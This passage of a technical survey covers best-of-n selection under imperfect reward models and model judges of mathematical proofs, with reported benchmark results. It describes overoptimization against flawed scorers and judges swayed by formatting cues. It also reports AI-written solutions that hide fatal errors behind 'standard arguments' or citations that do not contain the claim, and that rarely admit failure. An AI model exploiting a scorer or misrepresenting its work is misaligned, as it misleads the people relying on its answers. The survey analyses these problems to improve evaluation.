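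No selection rule can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C, which is 0.04 in the example. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot reach this limit in general, even with the best n. But it comes close if no answer's probability under the target is much more than C times its probability under the model. The first term then shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/C). In the example, the best n falls to about 19 and the shortfall to about 0.10. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition, because a target that always answers correctly can make every correct answer 1/p times as likely as it is under the model.

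### A sampler that limits its own greed

Huang and colleagues propose a rule with a separate setting, β, for how cautious it should be. It works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, (score − t)/β) over the candidates is 1.
3. Use w = max(0, (score − t)/β) as the weight for any candidate. This is how many times as likely the rule should be to return an answer as the model is to write it.
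4. Go through a second batch of n candidates and accept each with probability w/W, where W = (1 − t)/β is the largest possible weight. Return the first one accepted. If the rule accepts none, return one more draw, whatever its score.

Suppose four candidates score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and β = 0.1. The threshold is then 0.6, the weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and W is 4. The rule accepts an answer scoring 0.9 with probability 75% and one scoring 0.7 with probability 25%, so it returns the highest-scoring answer three times out of four. With β = 0.025, it would always return that answer.

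The weight stays below roughly 1/β however many candidates there are. Extra candidates therefore can't shift the choice towards ever rarer answers. They give a better estimate of the threshold and make it more likely that the rule accepts something before the batch runs out. Once n is somewhat larger than 1/β, the shortfall is at most, again without constants,

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The guarantee does not depend on n, so it holds for any larger sample. Quality may still fall as n grows, but not below the guaranteed level. The best β is ε/√C, which is 0.01 in the example and gives a shortfall of 0.12, compared with 0.22 for best-of-n. Choosing this β requires knowing ε and C, neither of which can be determined from the scores alone.

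The experiments give clearer evidence for the guarantee than for an advantage. The table shows how accuracy on GSM8K changed relative to a single answer when Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 candidates per problem.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
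| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The uncertainties are about one percentage point, so only the first row shows a clear difference. The comparison also favours the sampler, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each row but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect the gains are small because the answers are either right or wrong, and best-of-n is already close to the limit in that case.

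### Finding the turning point

When the only setting is the number of candidates, n, the simplest remedy is to stop increasing it before quality declines. Khalaf and colleagues study when there is a single best n. If candidates are ranked by score on a percentile scale from 0 to 1, a slight increase in n makes those below e^(−1/n) less likely to be chosen and those above it more likely. This boundary is 0.37 for n = 1 and 0.99 for n = 100.

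Suppose quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls beyond it. Increasing the number of candidates, n, helps at first, because most of the probability moves to better answers. Once an increase lowers the expected quality of the chosen answer, every later increase does too, because it moves probability further into the region where quality falls.

Khalaf and colleagues state this result for any bounded measure of true quality, but that is too broad. Suppose candidates are correct if their scores lie between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n accuracy is then 49% at n = 1, 92% at n = 5, below 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The result needs the extra condition that average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

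When the condition holds, the best n can be calculated. For example, let the average quality at percentile u be u − ½u⁵⁰, which starts to fall only in the top 6% of scores. The average quality of the best-of-n answer is

n/(n + 1) − n/(2(n + 50)).

This is 0.49 for a single answer, peaks at 0.83 with 11 candidates, and is back down to 0.52 with 1,000.

HedgeTune, a tuning method from Khalaf and colleagues, does the same with data. It takes answers whose scores and true quality are known, converts the scores to percentiles, and finds the setting at which a small increase no longer changes average quality. It can tune n in best-of-n or the settings of two softer rules.

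Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to

e^(λ · score).

At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-n. With λ = 5, candidates scoring 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 have chances of 72%, 27% and 1%. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, show that if the scores are percentiles, the KL divergence from the model is at most

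log( n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ)) ).

The upper limit on the divergence approaches λ as n grows, so with λ = 2 the divergence stays below 2 nats for any number of candidates, whereas best-of-n reaches 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Aminian and colleagues find that the softer choice helps most when the scorer is poor.

Best-of-Poisson instead draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. The chance of returning an answer at percentile u is (1 + μu)e^(μ(u−1)) times what it was under the model. This is very close to the exponential weighting that gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence. At the same average score, the divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum. The advantage is that the only setting, μ, can vary smoothly. Overoptimization still lowers quality when μ is too large.

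Khalaf and colleagues tested the rules on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a scorer they had made misleading only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on a gold model's labels. Where quality declined under best-of-n, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the scores.

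This tuning requires some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a model judge or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. That works if this scorer is much more accurate than the everyday one. If both make the same mistakes, HedgeTune will choose a setting that is too greedy.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A scorer's errors are likely to be largest on answers unlike those it learned from. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block try to recognise such answers one by one. They train a small network to predict what the reward model computes internally when it reads an ordinary answer. The network predicts well for familiar answers and badly for unusual ones, so its error serves as a warning. The method, called caution, returns the candidate with the highest value of

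score − weight · prediction error.

The network learned from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K training problems, and those answers did not need to be graded. The table shows accuracy with the OASST reward model at the best n up to 512, then at n = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
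| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The best weighting gave the penalty about 80% of the combined score. In a separate comparison at n = 512, caution raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.0% by using a network trained to predict the reward model's internal features, while a network trained to predict random features raised it to at most 74.9%. A larger network predicted the features more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, probably because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

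On the two harder sets, which the network had not trained on, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The penalty doesn't measure correctness, so it must have favoured some other feature that went with it. That feature may be format. In the paper's example, the reward model scored a long wrong solution that ignored the required format above a short correct one that followed it, and caution ranked them the other way round. The low accuracy on MATH-500 also suggests that the model lost many marks for format, since a single sample from the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right about 27% of the time in Bay and Yearick's data. If format does explain the gain, filtering out badly formatted answers might achieve part of it. Favouring familiar answers also works against correct answers that are unusual, as voting does.

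### When tuned best-of-n is good enough

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether best-of-n needs replacing. Block also co-wrote the two papers that propose alternatives. They observe that, when n was well chosen, best-of-n mostly did at least as well in practice as Huang and colleagues' sampler. In their theory, they measure success by win rate, the probability that the returned answer is better than a random answer from the model, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the scorer's error by δ, the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it puts in the wrong order, counting a disagreement over whether a pair is tied as half an error.

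Without logarithms, best-of-n's shortfall in win rate is at most about

n·δ + (the part of the target's probability that exceeds n times the model's).

The first term grows with n, so drawing too many candidates can still do harm. But there is a proof that no other rule can guarantee a much smaller shortfall than best-of-n with the optimal n.

This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another. Suppose nearly all of a model's research plans are worth between 0.50 and 0.51, but one in 1,000 is worth 1. A rule that misses the exceptional plan and returns one that beats 99% of the others has a win rate of 99%, but its average quality is nearly 0.5 lower than if it had returned the exceptional plan. The cases where best-of-n does badly in Huang and colleagues' proof depend on similarly rare answers, whose value the scorer gets badly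 wrong, and such answers barely affect win rate.

The right measure depends on the use. Win rate suits a chatbot whose users only say which answer they prefer. Average quality is a better guide if one plan could be far more valuable than the rest, or if one piece of advice could be dangerous. For questions with right and wrong answers, the choice makes no difference, because win rate rises and falls with accuracy. If the model is right with probability p and the selected answer is right with probability a, the win rate is ½ + (a − p)/2. Under both theories, best-of-n is close to the best possible rule for such questions, provided someone can find the right n.

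Sriraman and Block also offer a simple rule that stays safe for large n. It keeps the top 1/M of the candidates by score and returns one of them at random. No answer is more than M times as likely to be returned as to be drawn, so the rule's guarantee contains M·δ instead of n·δ. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 200 was wrong but outscored everything else, best-of-n with 1,000 candidates was right only 0.7% of the time. With M = 25, the new rule picks from the top 40, of which about 5 are flawed and 35 correct, so it is right about 88% of the time.

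M still has to suit the task. If 1% of candidates were correct instead of 5%, about 10 of the top 40 would be correct. Sriraman and Block therefore expect most people to keep using best-of-n unless they need a rule that works for any n.

### Combining votes and scores

When several candidates can share the same final answer, voting can protect against a single overrated candidate. Best-of-n can return different answers on repeated runs, and the correct answer is often the most likely result even when it is far from certain. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) estimates this most likely result from one batch of n candidates. It draws thousands of random subsets of m candidates, with repetition allowed, takes the best-scored candidate from each, and returns the final answer that wins most often.

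In effect, this is a vote in which higher-scoring candidates count for more. With a batch of n = 128 candidates and subsets of m = 11, the top candidate wins 8.3% of the subsets, the second 7.6% and the thirtieth 0.6%. A wrong answer with the highest score therefore loses to a correct answer that several other high-scoring candidates share. The subsets must be much smaller than the batch. If m equalled n, the top candidate would win 63% of the subsets, and the rule would give the same result as best-of-n.

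One can choose m without an answer key, either by setting it to the square root of n or by trying a series of sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and picking the size where the distribution of winners changes least from one size to the next. The two methods did about equally well.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested 30 combinations of a model, a reward model and a set of questions, with 128 candidates each. Their rule beat best-of-n in 25 of them. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B with the GRM reward model, using the second way of choosing m.

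| Selection rule | MATH-500 | Chemistry questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 64.0% | 49.0% | 77.7% |
| Majority vote | 66.4% | 52.5% | 76.2% |
| Vote weighted by scores | 67.5% | 53.1% | 54.9% |
| Majority of the Bests | 70.0% | 56.5% | 77.4% |

The rule helps most when the model and the scorer are both fairly good but neither is reliable. It does worse than best-of-n when the model is rarely right and the scorer is accurate, because a subset of m candidates often contains no correct answer. If a wrong answer is the most likely winner, the rule returns it more consistently than best-of-n does.

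In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) consider a system that may return k answers instead of one. Their rule discards every final answer that makes up less than a share α of the samples, then returns the k remaining answers with the highest scores. Discarding rare answers limits how large the scorer's error can be on those that remain. If the scorer's mean squared error is ε² and an answer has probability α, the error on that answer can't exceed ε/√α. With ε = 0.02, the score of an answer that occurs 1% of the time could be off by at most 0.2, while the score of one that occurs 0.01% of the time could be off by 1 or more.

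If only one answer is correct and its probability is 1/C, the rule's shortfall is at most the scorer's error on that answer plus a term proportional to ε√(C/k). Provably, no rule can guarantee much less. The proof sets α to three quarters of the correct answer's probability, a probability nobody knows in advance.

On MATH-500, with 500 samples from Qwen3-4B and one answer allowed, best-of-n was right 83.6% of the time, a majority vote 86.4%, and the new rule between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α. With ten answers allowed, all three rules included a correct one about 90% of the time. The new rule protects against a bad scorer, but here it beat a majority vote by at most one percentage point. A list of several answers is useful if the user can try them or has other information to choose by, but otherwise the user still has to choose one.

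### Choosing n from logged answers

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how to choose n with much less grading than HedgeTune needs. The method requires a log of prompts, each with one answer and a measure of how good that answer was, such as a user's rating or whether the task succeeded. It also needs extra ungraded answers to the same prompts from the same model, and the scorer's ratings of all the answers.

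The extra answers show where the graded answer ranks. If it outscores a share u of them, best-of-n would return it about n·u^(n−1) times as often as the model does. Weighting each graded result by this factor and averaging estimates the quality of best-of-n without running it and grading the winners. The same extra answers can be used for every n up to the size of the set.

The problem is that at large n, almost all the weight falls on the few graded answers that rank near the top. By the usual formula for weighted averages, 1,000 graded answers are worth only about eight equally weighted ones at n = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore add a model that predicts quality:

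estimate = average predicted quality of the best-of-n winner + average of n·u^(n−1) · (measured quality − predicted quality).

The second part corrects the predictions, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. In a simulation with a flawed predictor and n = 256, the predictions alone were off by 0.37, while the corrected estimate was off by 0.003. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. On GSM8K, also at n = 256, intervals based on weighting alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the corrected estimate's.

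For each n on a list, the method calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single answer. The bounds account for comparing several values of n. The method picks the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chance of doing worse than a single answer is at most about the error rate the user sets for the bounds. In tests with Qwen3.5-4B and the OASST reward model, this rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimate. Always using 256 candidates, or relying on the predictions alone, often did harm.

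The guarantee applies to average quality on prompts like those in the log, not to the answer to any particular question. A new model or a new kind of task requires a new log.

### Without any labels

One cannot tell from the scores alone when to stop drawing candidates. In Schweisthal and colleagues' GSM8K runs with OASST, the average score of the selected answer kept rising with the number of candidates, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Without labels, one can still limit this risk by stopping early, which sacrifices little quality if quality follows the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted. With a larger sample, picking from the top few per cent is safer than taking the top-scoring answer. If different candidates can give the same final answer, Majority of the Bests is another option, and its subsample size, m, can be chosen using the samples.

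The system could also decline to answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and declining is worth 0, answering pays only when the probability of being right exceeds

L/(1 + L).

For L = 4, the break-even accuracy is 80%. In Shu's experiment with seven judges, the majority was right 65% of the time when the vote was 4 to 3 and 86% otherwise. At these rates, answering would lose 0.75 on average after a 4–3 vote and gain 0.30 after a clearer one, so the system should decline to answer only when the vote is 4 to 3.

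But Shu knew these rates because the programs had known verdicts. Without labels, a system can decline the questions on which its samples or judges disagree most, but there is no way to know whether the remaining answers are right 86% of the time or 60%. Disagreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that every sample shares. Grading a small set of answers would help here too. If even the clearest votes are right less often than L/(1 + L), the system should decline the whole class of questions.

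## Do these findings hold where only experts can judge?

Most of the experiments so far used questions with an answer key, which may make selection look easier than it is elsewhere. Voting and commit-first judging need answers that can match, but two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely do. Proofs are also harder to mark right or wrong than numerical answers, because one expert can consider a gap fatal and another minor. Developers also tend to train scorers on questions much like the test questions.

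Proofs in ordinary language are a good test of whether these findings carry over, because people have graded thousands of them. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for competition problems. Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it, graded the proofs as correct or incorrect.

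Two human judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability e, then (1 − e)² + e² = 0.904, so e is about 5%. The majority of five GPT-5 verdicts matched the human grades on 90.8% of a test set, about as often as the two judges agreed with each other.

### Scoring proofs or comparing them

Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write eight proofs per problem and choose among them. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. Choosing the proof with the highest score on a scale of 0 to 7 raised this to 36%, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. Scoring stopped helping after five candidates, while the tournament's results kept improving. Over all 134 problems with usable results, the tournament improved on a single proof by 17 percentage points.

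*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored all 464 from 0 to 7. The proofs chosen by ProofGrader, a scorer built on o3, averaged 4.14 points. The best proof for each problem averaged 4.62, and those chosen by a judge that only accepted or rejected proofs averaged 2.48. ProofGrader also beat a knockout tournament and a comparison of all pairs. Some of the comparison methods showed signs of getting worse as the number of candidates grew towards 16.

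But ProofGrader reads a reference solution and a marking scheme based on it, and nobody has either for an open question. Without them, o3 chose clearly worse proofs. Ma and colleagues separately tested how the missing material affects scores on 435 proofs. Without it, o3 gave weak proofs, worth 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too many. It gave good proofs about 0.8 points fewer than with the material. The scores of good and bad proofs were therefore closer together, which makes it easier for a random error to change the winner. DeepSeek-R1 was a much worse judge. Without the material, its ranking of proofs for the same problem had a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts' ranking.

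In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve the disagreement by running both methods on both sets of proofs with two open models. They averaged 32 judgments per proof and repeated everything eight times. Neither method was consistently better. Reference solutions and marking schemes did not help, and one of the models did worse with them.

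Choosing proofs by scores from 0 to 7 earned more points than choosing them by accept-or-reject verdicts, but it did not consistently produce more correct proofs. The finer scores therefore mostly helped to find the best of the wrong proofs. That may be useful to a contestant who can get partial credit, but much less so to someone who needs a correct proof.

The two sets are also small. Only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof among the 16 candidates, and a single problem changes accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. I would therefore not choose between scoring and comparing based on either original study.

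Mahdavi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods when there are hundreds of candidates. They use a knockout to reduce 256 proofs to 16, then judge each remaining proof 32 times to choose the winner. On one problem from the 2025 USA olympiad, this chose a correct proof half the time, while a knockout alone never did. They tried only that one problem with proofs, so the result is little more than a demonstration.

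### Judges that respond to style

A judge can match many human grades without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marks a proof correct only if it contains a row of three dashes and does not contain the word "triangle". It matched 65% of the human grades in a test set from the Open Proof Corpus. The rule worked because models were bad at geometry, and OpenAI's models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used the dashes to separate sections.

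According to Dekoninck and colleagues, only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so calling every proof wrong would score 64%, almost as high as the 65%. (Mahdavi and colleagues give a baseline of 53%, which doesn't fit the 36% figure.) A small neural network provides better evidence. It received only a list of numbers representing each text's meaning and reached 75%, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.

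Such cues are much less useful for selection, because candidates written by one model for one problem share a topic and probably formatting. A judge's accuracy on a mixed collection can therefore overstate its ability to choose among them, just as differences between prompts inflated the correlations that Landesberg measured.

Questions with answer keys helped detect this. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on human grades and tested it on other contest proofs. Before training, 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct, and afterwards 54% were. They then gave it solutions to problems with numerical answers, half of them right. Among the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, a difference within the noise. It also accepted far fewer of the right solutions, 17% compared with 67% before training.

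A strict judge may be right to reject some solutions with correct answers, since their reasoning can be flawed. But more than a third of the solutions that the stricter judge accepted had wrong answers. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training taught the model to notice signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, more than to check the mathematics.

GPT-5 also graded 48 proofs of two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Its accuracy was 85%, not far below its result on the Open Proof Corpus, yet every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a majority of five verdicts nor a reference solution fixed this. A much weaker model had written the proofs, so using a judge stronger than the model being judged doesn't guarantee that accepted proofs are correct either.

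### An olympiad system and its official grade

At IMO 2026, official graders marked proofs that an AI system had selected by itself. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and no proof assistant.

For each problem, the three versions write 384 proofs. Two of the versions then judge every proof eight times each, and a proof passes only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. If none passes, the system rewrites the most promising proofs using the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds.

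The final choice is a separate stage. Each version of the model can contribute one proof that passed, so there are at most three finalists. All three versions score each finalist 16 times on a scale from 0 to 7, and the system submits the one with the highest average across its 48 scores. A tie goes to the shorter proof. If no proof passed, the highest-ranked one is the only finalist.

The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. Four proofs received full marks, and the proofs for problems 3 and 6 received one point each. The system's own judges had estimated about 32 points, and so did a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 that graded the proofs afterwards. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where judges from four companies overrated the proofs. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot".

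The rule that required 16 full marks seems to have done better than the average scores. A search normally ends soon after a proof passes, but the searches for problems 3 and 6 ran until the time limit, so presumably nothing had passed. If so, every proof that passed was correct, and the system had a warning about problems 3 and 6. The final stage would also have had nothing to choose between on those two problems. The official result covers only one submission on each of six problems, so it can't show how much the 48 scores contributed.

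Moshkov and colleagues studied the 16-judgment rule on 300 other proofs, using the jury's grades as the truth:

| Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Passing the strictest test multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 17 (18.7/1.1), while passing the middle one multiplies them by only about 2.4 (40.6/17.0). The strict test is practical because a rejected proof stays in the pool and can still be improved or submitted, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search. The figure of 17 is uncertain because it depends on just two accepted proofs. One had only a minor flaw. The other rested on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion, but all three versions of the model had given it full marks eight times out of eight,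 so no stricter threshold would have caught it.

The grades also come from the jury rather than a human. The jury had overrated two of the six official proofs, so the system may accept wrong proofs more often than measured.

### Open problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database of Paul Erdős's questions listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened when mathematicians checked the results. Aletheia's built-in model judge had approved solutions to 212 problems. The mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200:

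| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct and answers the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Nobody graded the other 488 problems, but the judge approved a flawed solution on at least a fifth of the problems that Aletheia could not solve. That minimum assumes Aletheia had no correct solution to any of the 488, which gives 137 of about 625. The judge was filtering across problems, not choosing among candidates for one problem, but an approved wrong answer does the same damage in both cases.

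The 50 solutions in the middle row failed in a way that answer keys almost never reveal. Some problem statements had lost a condition in copying. More often, Aletheia had chosen the wrong meaning of a technical term, which tended to make the problem trivial. In one case, the database had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but the wording was flawed. Neither Lean nor a judge that receives only the problem and the solution can detect these errors.

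A correct solution also had to be new, and 8 of the 13 remaining problems already had a solution in the literature. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but further searching reduced this to five. They found searching the literature harder than checking the proofs.

Newer models are probably much more reliable, since OpenAI withdrew few of the proofs in its October 2026 release in the first days after publishing them. But OpenAI's figures aren't directly comparable with those of Feng and colleagues, who counted everything their judge approved. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published results on only 372 of them.

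Requiring Lean proofs from the start avoids the model judge. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) does this for 68 problems that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem.

### Research problems with known solutions

The First Proof project tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could post solutions and there was no formal grading. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

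*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round, in which four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. Two or three experts, from a pool of 30, refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor repairs.

The referees repeatedly noticed that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. Some solutions supported a key claim with "standard arguments" or with citations to papers that did not contain it. One relied on a lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work, but the referees found a counterexample to the lemma. This pattern can mislead any judge that takes detail as a sign of care, because most of the text is correct and the error is in the briefest part.

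*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) shows how hard the choice can be, using two solutions by Aletheia to the same First Proof problem, one valid and one not. The invalid solution has a well-hidden fatal error, followed by a second proof that depends on the first. GPT-5.4 had trouble identifying the exact error and could easily be distracted by an assumption that experts in the field take for granted. To test whether their judge could find the real error, the researchers removed the second proof and stated the assumption explicitly, which someone choosing between the two solutions would not have known to do.

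In the second and third rounds, a system that used much more computation did better than a single query to the model it was mainly built on. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system solved 6 of 9 problems correctly in the second round, at about $350 per problem, while GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved 4, at $12 per problem. For the third round, First Proof (2026) reports 9 of 10 for ProofCouncil and 7 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, at total costs of $1,888 and $36. ProofCouncil also calls other companies' models, so better selection may explain only part of the gain.

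The third round also gave negative scores for wrong solutions, to encourage systems to return nothing when they had no good answer. Systems rarely do this without a penalty. In the Open Proof Corpus, models admitted that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, an Anthropic system based on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the third round's ten problems and got three of the other five right. Scores ran from −1 to 1, so if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, a system breaks even at 50% accuracy. Siege was right on 60% of the problems it attempted, just above that threshold. But GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten problems and got 70% right, so declining half of them did not make Siege's answers more reliable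 than Astra's.

A proof contains everything an expert needs to judge it, but the value of a research idea depends on what happens when someone tries it. Si and colleagues (2025) found that research ideas rated highly on paper were rated lower after people had carried them out. A rule that picks the plan experts like best may therefore repeat their errors, even if it predicts their ratings perfectly. In AI safety research, such errors could go unnoticed for a long time. A plan meant to prevent a rare failure can appear to work simply because the failure has not happened yet.

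### Comparison with answer-key results

Several findings from answer-key benchmarks also appear in human-graded studies. Choosing among several answers gives better results than a single attempt, but model judges do worst where correct answers are rare. Models are also poor judges of their own work. Three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues compared were least accurate on their own proofs, and o3 judged only 77% of its own proofs correctly. Ma and colleagues found that each of three judges made its largest errors on proofs from its own model family. Repeating a judgment does not remove an error that every judge makes, as the olympiad result shows.

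The human grades are less certain than an answer key. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses the second First Proof round as a benchmark for judges, but leaves out one system's error-filled solutions and any solution on which the referees disagreed, which reduces 39 solutions to 16. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the solutions that were hard even for experts to grade, so a judge's score on the rest may be too high.

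The largest gap in the evidence is that people graded few candidates per problem. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall only after about 400 candidates, and a rare flaw may not matter until there are hundreds. People graded 8 candidates per problem in the Open Proof Corpus and 16 in Ma and colleagues' test. Nemotron generated hundreds, but official graders saw only one proof per problem. These experiments therefore can't show whether overoptimization sets in with hundreds of candidates when experts define true quality.

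Filling the gap would take a lot of expert time. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading a set of university-level proofs. Grading 1,000 candidates for each of 60 problems would mean grading 60,000 proofs, about twelve times the number in the Open Proof Corpus. Grading only the winners at a few values of n, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, would require at most 180 grades for 60 problems. That would be enough to detect a large fall in quality, but it wouldn't show how many correct proofs the selection rule had passed over.
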